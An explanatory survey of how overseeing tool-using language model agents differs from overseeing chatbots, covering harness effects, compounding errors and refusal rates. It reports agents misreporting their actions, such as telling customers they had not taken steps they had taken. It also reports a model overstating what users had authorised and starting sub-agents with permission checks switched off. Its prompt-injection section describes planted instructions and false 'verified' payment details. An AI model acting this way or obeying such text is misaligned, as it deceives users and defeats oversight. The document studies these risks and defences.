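# Oversight of language model agents that use tools and chain calls, compared with single-model deployment

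## How an agent differs from a model that answers a question

A language model agent is an application in which a language model chooses its own next step, acts through other programs (such as a search engine or a payment service) and uses the results to decide how to continue. Companies use agents to write and test software, research subjects on the web and handle customers' refunds. With a chatbot, by contrast, a person asks something, reads the reply and decides what to do about it. Overseeing an agent means supervising it so that people notice its failures and can correct them. This is harder than supervising a chatbot, mainly because an agent may have spent money or changed files before anyone has an answer to read.

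### The model and the application around it

A *model* is a trained network, which consists of an architecture and a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values come from training. Given some text, the network computes a probability for each possible next fragment. Software picks one fragment, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks the marker that ends the reply. Because the model only computes these probabilities, it cannot look up a train time or send an email, and it keeps no memory of earlier conversations.

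An *application* is a model plus the interface, standing instructions, tools, memory and permissions built around it. ChatGPT is an application, and the GPT model inside it is one component. EU law calls the whole an "AI system". An application can involve several parties. The model developer trains the network, the application builder assembles the product, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and the user gives it tasks. One company may hold more than one of these roles, as OpenAI does by training a model and building ChatGPT on it.

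The simplest application is a *single-model deployment*. The user types a message, and the application combines it with the builder's instructions and the earlier messages into one long text, the *context*, which it sends to the model. The application then shows the model's reply to the user. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the application resends the earlier conversation with each new message. A bad reply can still do harm, for instance if someone follows wrong advice about a medicine, but a person decides whether to act on it.

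### The agent's loop

An agent needs a further piece of software, the *harness*, which runs the model again and again, executes its requests, keeps track of the task and enforces permissions. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how engineers build agents, describe the harness as the runtime environment that holds memory, reusable instructions and connections to tools together. A typical run goes like this:

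1. The user states a goal.
2. The harness builds a context from the goal, the builder's instructions and a description of each available tool.
3. The model produces either ordinary text or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a hotel search with a city and two dates.
4. The harness checks the tool call and runs it. It may first pause and show the user an *approval prompt*, which lets her allow or refuse the action.
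5. The harness adds the result to the context and calls the model again.
6. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for programmers, describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". A limit on steps stops runs that do not end by themselves. In *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that turns questions about a company's data into charts, and one of its tasks ran past the step limit.

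In this loop, the model only writes requests for actions, and ordinary software executes or rejects them. Wu and colleagues designed their agent this way, with the model proposing an action and conventional code checking the arguments, obtaining approval, running the tool and recording what happened. As long as the harness is the only route to the tools, every action passes through a point where somebody could inspect or block it. The harness can also keep a *trace*, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results in one task.

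### Fixed chains

Some applications call a model several times and are still not agents. In a *fixed chain*, the builder decides the order of the calls. One call might write an outline, the next might check it against a list of criteria, and a third might write the document. Anthropic's guide calls such designs "workflows" and reserves "agents" for applications in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

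The distinction matters to a supervisor because the builder of a fixed chain can list the possible steps in advance and put a check between any two of them. An agent's steps do not exist until the model picks them, so a rule for an agent has to apply to a kind of action ("ask before any payment") instead of a place in a sequence. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but warns that they cost more and can compound their errors. It advises builders to use the simplest design that works, which is often a single well-prepared model call.

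In practice, the line between workflows and agents is blurry. In one design in Anthropic's guide, *Building effective agents*, a central model breaks a task into pieces at run time and hands them to other models. Anthropic counts this as a workflow, although the model rather than the builder decides what the pieces are. Other people draw the line elsewhere or don't draw it at all. In a blog note on the guide with the same title, Willison complained that most people who say "agent" assume everybody shares their definition.

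### Booking a hotel room

Suppose a user needs a hotel room in Lisbon for under 150 euros a night. She asks a chatbot for suggestions and gets four names. When she looks them up, she finds that one hotel has closed and another costs 210 euros, so she books one of the other two. Because she makes the booking herself, she sees every suggestion before it takes effect.

A travel company could handle the same request with a fixed chain. One model call extracts the city, dates and budget from her message. Ordinary code then queries a database of rooms. Another model call writes up the five best matches, and the page shows them with a button beside each. The extraction may go wrong, and she may overlook a wrong date in the results, but the builder has made sure that no room is booked until she presses a button, whatever the model writes.

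Now she tells an agent to find a room and book it. The run might look like this:

| What the agent does | Effect outside the application | When the user can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads her calendar for the conference dates | None | During the run if she is watching, or later in the trace |
| Searches a booking site | None to speak of | During the run if she is watching, or later in the trace |
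| Opens three hotels' pages, with guest reviews | None, but strangers' text is now in the context | During the run if she is watching, or later in the trace |
| Books the cheapest room and pays 260 euros | Money leaves her account and the hotel holds a room | Before payment if the harness shows an approval prompt, otherwise afterwards |
| Emails the booking details to the conference organiser | Another person has the message | Before sending if the harness shows an approval prompt, otherwise afterwards |
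| Reports that the room is booked | None | At once, with the payment and the email already behind her |

If the organisers have moved the conference by a week and the calendar entry is out of date, the agent picks up the wrong dates when it reads the calendar. That step looks like the most harmless on the list, but the mistake costs money three rows further down. An approval prompt that shows the hotel, price and dates gives the user a chance to catch the mistake if she remembers the new dates. She will not learn that the cheapest rate is non-refundable unless the prompt shows that too.

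### What changes for the people who supervise

In a plain chat, the user writes or pastes in nearly everything the model reads, apart from the developer's instructions. An agent also fetches text that nobody on the user's side has seen, and this text enters the same context as the user's instructions. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone plants a sentence in a source such as a hotel review, and the agent may follow it as a command.

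An agent's final message also differs from a chatbot's answer. A supervisor can check a chatbot by reading its answer, but an agent's final message is an account of actions already taken, written by the same model that chose them. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, argue that a supervisor should compare the observed state of the world with what the user asked for, and not merely ask the model whether it believes it succeeded. In the hotel case, the supervisor would look for the reservation in the hotel's own records.

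An agent's errors can also build up across steps. If a task takes 20 steps, each step goes right 98% of the time and a single failure spoils the result, the whole run goes right only about 67% of the time (0.98^20). This calculation simplifies real runs, in which agents can notice a failed step and try again, but one misreading can also throw off every later step. Either way, a person who inspects a single step may find nothing wrong with it, as with the payment above, which was made correctly but for the wrong week.

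An agent's memory and permissions can outlast a task. Zhou and colleagues describe memory systems that carry a user's preferences, past runs and resolved ambiguities into later sessions, so a wrong fact that the agent stores in March can affect a trip in June. Zhu and Cai add that several separate things can persist, including the conversation, the stored memory, the record that allows an interrupted task to resume, and the agent's standing authority to act. Clearing one does not necessarily clear the others, so a user who deletes the conversation may not have withdrawn the agent's access to her card.

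An agent's parts often come from different companies. The travel company may license its model from one firm, buy the harness from another and connect to a booking service run by a third. Anthropic's guide points builders to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools that other companies supply. Such an arrangement can easily leave nobody with all the information. The booking service has the reservation but not the user's request, and the model developer has the text of the request but cannot see her bank account. Zhu and Cai also distinguish the people who bear the consequences without having delegated anything, like the conference organiser who receives the email. They argue that such people need their own ways to learn of an agent's action, contest it and obtain a remedy.

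### From WebGPT to general-purpose agents

Researchers developed the parts of the loop over about two years. In 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could run searches and follow links in a text-only browser before answering a question. ReAct, in 2022, prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning, actions and the results of those actions. Toolformer, in 2023, was a model that had learned when to call an outside program and how to use what the program returned. Zhu and Cai trace today's reusable loop to ReAct, Toolformer and similar work. Early agents performed poorly. In the original results for WebArena, a set of tasks on working websites, the best agent ran on GPT-4 and completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

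In 2024 researchers writing on the Berkeley AI Research blog popularised the phrase "compound AI systems" for applications that combine several model calls with search and other tools, and argued that the best results increasingly came from such combinations. General-purpose agents have become mass products since 2025. OpenAI released Codex, at first a tool for programmers, in April 2025. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's own usage data, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report that active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people outside the original audience of software developers. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report on a broader McKinsey survey of organisations in *The state of AI in 2026*. In it, 40% of respondents at organisations with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue said they were scaling up agents, compared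 with 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey ran in May and June and had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). It relies on what respondents say about their employers and does not count the agents in use.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Since no sharp line separates agents from other software, some researchers prefer to ask how agentic an application is. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to give a yes-or-no definition and named four characteristics that tend to increase agency, especially in combination:

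- *Underspecification* is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without concrete directions on how to reach it.
- *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

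Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and searches the literature itself, as WebGPT could to some extent, so the person no longer chooses which papers to include. The hotel agent likewise ranks high on underspecification, because the user never said which site to use or how to weigh price against distance. It ranks high on directness of impact if it pays without asking. An approval prompt before payment lowers the directness without changing the model, so directness is the characteristic a builder can most easily adjust.

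Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they tie mostly to directness of impact. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they do a narrow job and affect only the product they are making, so the paper counts them as autonomous but not as agents. Chan and colleagues also address the objection that talk of machine agency may distract from the people who are responsible. Some critics go further and call AI agency a myth that hides human decisions and labour. Chan and colleagues share the worry, but they argue that people who deny that a system has any agency will not notice when they hand their own over to it. Responsibility stays with humans in any case, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

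The four characteristics do not add up to one score. According to Zhu and Cai, a single scale of autonomy misleads because people say "more agentic" when they mean a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task or a more consequential environment, and none of these implies the others. For example, a weak model may hold broad credentials while a strong one has no authority to act. Zhu and Cai therefore examine a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), made up of the model, the harness, the environment it acts in, and the user or institution that delegates the task. Moving the hotel agent from a practice copy of the booking site to the live one changes only E, but a wrong date now costs somebody 260 euros.

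## Why tests of a model do not settle how an application behaves

Published test results usually give one score per model, but nobody deploys a model on its own. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) points out that banks evaluate models but deploy them inside harnesses. The same model can behave differently if there is a change in its harness, tools or permissions, or in the people around it. The size of the difference depends a great deal on which behaviour one measures.

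### Errors over many steps

If each of n steps independently goes right with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n, as in the earlier 20-step example. A model that gets 99% of steps right would finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right would finish it about 90% of the time. A gap of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps therefore becomes a gap of more than 50 points on the whole task.

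Now say that the agent, its harness or a person catches and repairs a fraction r of the errors. A step then ends badly only when it goes wrong and nothing repairs it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the task succeeds with probability

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

With p = 0.99, r = 0.9 and n = 100, this is about 0.90. Catching nine errors in ten therefore helps as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many. But r depends largely on things outside the model, such as whether a tool returns a clear error message, whether the harness runs a check and whether anybody is watching. A test of single replies measures something like p, but not r.

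Repair matters a lot in practice. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, carried out 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, and used language models to search 1,634 of the traces for particular behaviours. On two of the benchmarks, which cover scientific programming and the reproduction of published results, agents almost never finished a run without at least one failed tool call, even when they got the answer right in the end. Runs in which the agent fixed an error partway through were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. (This is a correlation, and easier tasks may simply be easier to repair.)

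Real errors are not independent. They cluster in particular tasks, so p^n underestimates how many tasks succeed. If every step goes right in half of all tasks, and the other half have p = 0.98, the average step still goes right 99% of the time, but about 57% of 100-step tasks succeed instead of 37%. But whatever caused an error often makes the check miss it too. The hotel agent that took the wrong week from an old calendar entry could compare its booking with that same entry and find that the two match.

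Huyut found a case of this in a simulated retail bank, where a second copy of the agent's own model reviewed each action before it ran. On claims about unauthorised payments, the agents handled 68.8% of cases correctly without the reviewer and 87.5% with it. On requests to withdraw from a credit agreement, which customers may do within 14 days of signing, they handled 66.7% correctly with or without the reviewer. Huyut thinks the reviewer probably miscounted the days just as the agent had. The reviewer therefore removed about 60% of the failures in the first kind of case and none in the second, so no single value of r would describe both.

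One successful run is also weak evidence that an agent will succeed consistently. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, as evidence that an agent that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable when it must succeed on every attempt.

### One model in several harnesses

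The most direct way to measure what the harness contributes is to keep the model fixed and change the harness. Kapoor and colleagues did this on several benchmarks. A task-specific harness beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of repairs to real software. On a test of everyday web tasks, Claude models did better with one browser harness and OpenAI's models with another.

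Later work reports similar kinds of gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of test results, lists GPT-5.4 at 45.1% on the CocoaBench benchmark in two harnesses and at 36.6% in a third. The third also cost the most, at $2.30 per task compared with $0.70 and $1.00 for the other two.

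Part of such a gap may come from run-to-run variation rather than the harness, because an agent's results can differ even when nothing has changed. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that almost all published comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once. They tested seven models in three harnesses that programmers use in practice (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), then repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, another collection of software repairs, swapping the harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently best across models, and on a larger set of 447 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points.

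Liu and Han found some real harness effects, but they were specific to particular pairings of model and harness. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one of the Qwen models, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks and found a similar pattern. Choosing a harness separately for each model beat choosing one for all of them in each of 20 repetitions, measured on tasks that were not used to make the choice. If a harness added ten points to one model, a builder therefore has little reason to expect the same gain with another.

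An agent's permissions and environment can matter more than which harness it runs in. Liu and Han blocked all network access except to the model because, in early runs with web access, agents had fetched the published fix from GitHub, which hosts the projects, in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The model and the task were the same, but a pass with web access could mean that the agent had looked up the answer.

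### Harness effects on safety

A supervisor may care more about whether an agent stays within its rules than about how well it repairs software. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest controlled study of safety scores, found that the harness had a small effect on average. It tested six leading models on social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user). Each model answered largely the same questions directly and through three harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Scores for two of the harnesses, one that loops between reasoning and action and one that uses several agents, stayed within 2 points of those for direct use.

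The third harness lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. It split each question into pieces, sent them to separate model calls and combined the answers. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the intermediate calls answered a different question from the one on the test. Averaging over models also hides changes in opposite directions. On sycophancy, this harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

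Gringras measured answers to questions, but an agent's safety also depends on what it does. Huyut's bank study comes closer to measuring that, because its agents could refund fees, transfer money and cancel loans under a manual based on EU law. Four models of moderate size, which a bank could run on its own machines, each handled 156 cases in five harnesses. In the first, a fixed chain, ordinary software looked everything up in advance and the model made one decision. In the other four, the model worked in a loop and chose its own tool calls. A program scored the agents' executed actions and messages. The table gives the share of cases in which an agent neither broke a rule nor refused something it should have done.

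| Model | Fixed chain | Plain loop | Loop, manual only through search | Loop, long customer history | Loop with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Of the four models, the Qwen model was the most compliant when there was a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules. The second DeepSeek model's compliance hardly changed. With 156 cases per cell, neighbouring figures are too close to rank, and a formal test of whether the models respond differently to the harnesses was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). The differences across all models are easier to interpret. The reviewer cut the share of cases with a violation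 from 9.6% to 6.4%. Agents that had to search the manual broke a rule in 17.1% of cases when the search failed to find a relevant section, compared with 10.3% when it succeeded. Adding 80 harmless entries of customer history raised the violation rate slightly, from 9.6% to 11.1%.

### Refusing in chat and refusing as an agent

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and for years they tested this mostly by reading the models' replies. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would carry out such requests with tools. They wrote 110 openly malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, and supplied imitation tools so that no harm could follow. When the researchers made no attempt to trick the models, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the requests, GPT-4o mini 22% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%. They concluded that safety training might not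 fully transfer from chat to agents. These models are now old, but later researchers have compared chat and agent settings directly.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave AgentHarm's requests to eight open models, first as plain conversation and then in steps that approached full tool use. Refusal rates fell in every model, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 94% of the requests to refusing under 10%. Part of the drop reflects the last step, which instructed the models to carry out the action. But refusal rates had already fallen by 6 to 39 points when the models could see the tools but were instructed to answer in conversation. A system prompt (the builder's standing instructions) that encouraged tool use without offering any tools made no consistent difference.

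Comparing a model's refusals in chat with its refusals when using tools can mislead if the model refuses little in chat, because its refusal rate has little room to fall. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, and measured how often the matching request with tools led to a forbidden call. Across five open models, the share ranged from 10% to 52%. Command R 7B had the lowest share, but not because it was especially careful. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule. Adding a safety reminder to the builder's instructions cut the share from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B.

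These studies used small or middle-sized open models, some of them dated. The effect looks smaller in leading models, at least when tools are optional. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that combined text and an image, with and without tools for zooming, labelling, reading text and running code. All 11 refused less often with tools. Failure rates rose by an average of 5.7 points, with increases ranging from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common with each further tool call. What the tools returned hardly mattered, since a fake zoom that returned the original image gave nearly the same failure rate as a real one. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%, which suggests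 that the models had lost track of the request among the tool results. However, these tests covered only harmful answers, not harmful actions.

Agents may also break ordinary business rules when nobody has asked for anything malicious. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models the same prompts and policies in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Both models followed the policies every time when they could only write text, but violation rates reached 85% when they had tools. Two models in one artificial setting are weak evidence for any general rate, but the result shows that a model can pass every text-only test and still break the same rules often when it has tools.

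A model sometimes refuses a request in its reply while carrying it out through tool calls in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found this in all six leading models they tested. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it called the tools that fetched and exported clinical data. Most of their scenarios involved deliberate attempts to get round a refusal, so the frequencies do not describe ordinary use. Huyut's customers were only ordinary or impatient, but in 26% of the violations the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken, so someone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

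### The vending machine

The trials so far changed the harness or the tools. Two experiments by Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* show what can happen when different people use the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked for them and ended the month with a loss. It once proposed delivering products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

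Anthropic repeated the experiment some months later with better models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive. Results in the company's offices improved substantially. The same system then ran at the *Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

In Zhu and Cai's terms, the model and the harness stayed the same while the environment and the users changed. Each site had only one trial, so some of the difference may be luck. Still, a good record in one office did not predict the result in the next. Gardhouse and colleagues note that users in both places could easily manipulate the agent's decisions, and a trial among coworkers covers only the manipulation they happen to try.

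### What carries over from the model

Much carries over from one harness to another, especially capability. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on AI research and development, ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in three harness settings, and the models ranked in the same order in each. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every harness, while the weakest model never solved more than 15. They also cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness.

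Some dispositions also carry over. In Takehi and colleagues' results, the five models that refused most reliably without tools were also the five most reliable with them. The models differed by about 50 points, far more than tools changed any one model's results. A buyer who picks the model with a much better refusal record will probably still have the better one after building an agent on it. When models are close, as in Huyut's bank, which one ranks first may depend on the harness.

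A model test can show that a capability exists and can distinguish between models whose abilities differ widely. A low score is weaker evidence that a capability is absent. In one comparison that Liu and Han describe, the same harness scored 19.1% when researchers had connected it minimally to the benchmark and 73.4% when they had connected it fully. A high score also does not show how long an agent can safely run alone. One popular measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. As Zhu and Cai point out, its tasks are comparatively tidy, and many deployments need a success rate far above 50%.

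Testing a model cannot settle some questions, because the answers depend on facts the model does not have. Narayanan and Kapoor argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their example is a phishing email, which may read exactly like a legitimate one. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email never sees. They allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the context. They were writing mainly about deliberate misuse, but the hotel agent is in a similar position when it cannot tell from the conversation whether a card belongs to the user or to her employer.

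Developers have responded by testing models inside harnesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents, and prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing. It also compares settings and reports that the safety instructions in Anthropic's own chat application improved the model's handling of harmful requests, as Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 5 in July. Such tests give a better picture of how the developer's own products behave, but they cannot cover the tools, permissions and customers of every company that builds on the model. For this reason, Huyut recommends that banks validate each pairing of model and harness and check the log of actions.

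Even tests in the right harness can miss rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found a few cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started sub-agents with those checks switched off. It did so each time to finish the user's task, and such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 completions would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time.

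## Outside text that redirects an agent

An agent that does well in its builder's tests can still go wrong because of something a stranger wrote. The people who write the web pages and emails it reads have no duty to the user, and some may want to exploit the agent. A closed conversation between a user and a model mostly avoids this problem.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Conventional software can separate commands from data. A well-built booking database stores the guest comment "cancel all reservations" without cancelling anything. A language model has no such barrier, because fetched pages sit in the same context as the user's request. Labels mark where each part of the context came from, and developers train models to give outside text less authority, but a model can still follow outside instructions it should ignore. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January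 2025 post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats prompt injection as the latest form of an old security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

Chat users can run into the same problem. If a recruiter pastes a CV into a chatbot, a hidden sentence in the CV may change the summary. But the recruiter chose the document, and the chatbot can only reply with text. Anthropic says browsing is riskier because every page, advertisement and embedded document can carry an instruction, and because an attacker who gains influence over a browser agent can make it follow links, fill in forms and download files.

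### What an attack needs

An injected instruction can do serious harm only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to something valuable, and can act or send information out. Programmers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The hotel agent meets all three conditions, since it reads guest reviews, holds the user's card and calendar, and can make payments and send emails. Without the card, a planted sentence could not make it spend money. If it read only text the user had written, a stranger could not plant instructions, but this is hard to ensure because even a calendar may contain invitations from outsiders.

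Sometimes the user carries out the action that the outside text was meant to cause. If a hidden note in a CV leads an agent to rank that candidate first, the recruiter may read the ranking and make the offer, even though the agent has no power to hire anyone.

### Poor sources and pages written for agents

Search results can also mislead an agent without any injection. The agent may rely on a poor source, such as an old blog post that recommends a hotel now closed for building work. A defence against injection would not help. The remedy is to check dates and compare sources, which the user no longer does herself once she has delegated the search.

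Other pages manipulate agents with false information instead of commands. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes early web-based attacks that failed against every leading model, followed by a subtler kind. In a financial scenario, a page falsely stated that the account the agent was about to pay was under official review, and supplied a "verified" replacement. The agent switched accounts to avoid the one that now appeared unsafe.

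False facts in outside text are harder to catch than commands. A scanner that looks for instructions may find none, and the resulting action resembles what the user asked for. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a supplier, and the agent might take the wrong account number from an altered invoice. To catch the error, someone has to check the number against a record the attacker could not alter.

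### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed the results with staff from AI developers, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent, and a fake marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

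Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability did not reliably predict resistance, so a buyer cannot assume that a more capable model is safer to expose to the web. Newer models have since replaced these and often resist attacks better. When the researchers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

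Attacks were easier in the competition in one respect, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. But the rates also count every failed draft, and an attacker can reuse any text that works. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

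Attackers succeed more often when they try repeatedly and when they tailor the attack to the model. VentureBeat reports that, against a Claude model from early 2026 without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1%. If attempts were independent, about 20 without safeguards would have raised the rate above 98%, so some targets evidently resisted no matter how often the attacker tried. In CAISI's 2025 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest attack that government testers built for that model. That model is long out of date, but the difference shows how much testing with only existing attacks can understate the risk.

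### Defences and what they cost

Developers can train a model to resist injected instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by an attacker model, GPT-Red. According to The Hacker News (2026), one class of direct attack, in which the user's own message carries the instruction, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported scores above 97% on several tests with planted text. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) describes an informal trial in which anyone could try to extract a secret from an agent by email, and some 6,000 attempts failed.

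Training makes attacks rarer but does not guarantee protection. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". More training examples do not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over.

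Resisting embedded instructions can also make an agent worse at its job. If a user asks for an exact copy of a paragraph that contains an instruction, the agent should copy the instruction without obeying it. A heavily defended agent may leave it out, perhaps without telling the user. An ordinary security test would count that as a success, although the copy is wrong. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) therefore scores whether agents process such text correctly as well as whether they obey it, and records when they omit it without saying so.

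Builders can also scan outside content as it arrives. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a detector examines each tool result before the model reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the detector adds a warning to suspicious text, telling the model to treat it with caution and return to the user's request, rather than deleting it. A false alarm therefore does less harm than if the text were deleted, but the model still reads any real attack. A separate automatic reviewer, which is not given the tool results, checks the agent's actions.

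A scanner may flag text for the wrong reason. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines detectors that read a model's internal state. One of its tests keeps the formatting of an injection but replaces the attacker's task with a harmless notice, which a good detector should let through. As the title suggests, the detectors also pick up features of the surrounding conversation. Builders should therefore test a scanner on harmless messages from their own application rather than rely only on its score elsewhere.

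A more radical design uses separate models to plan actions and to read untrusted text. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads outside text and extracts values such as a price or a date, but it cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and, before each tool call, checks whether the tool may receive the values passed to it. A hotel review could still make the second model report a wrong price, but it could not add a step that emails the user's card details to a stranger.

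These designs make an agent less flexible. It can plan in advance how to "book the cheapest of these five hotels", but not how to "do whatever the organiser's email asks", because those steps depend on the untrusted text. Somebody also has to write the rules about which values may go where. Dziemian and colleagues still call for designs of this general kind, since some attacks in the competition worked across many models and scenarios with only small changes.

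Tracking where data came from can protect an agent that still plans as it goes. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that records the origins of every file. If an agent makes a file z from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the file inherits all their origins:

L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The monitor can then stop an agent from sending an approved recipient a file made from data the user wanted kept private. In 120 runs with malicious content, an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B carried out a forbidden action in 43.3% of runs without the monitor and 5.0% with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 legitimate tasks without the monitor and 100 with it. Results for a second small model were similar.

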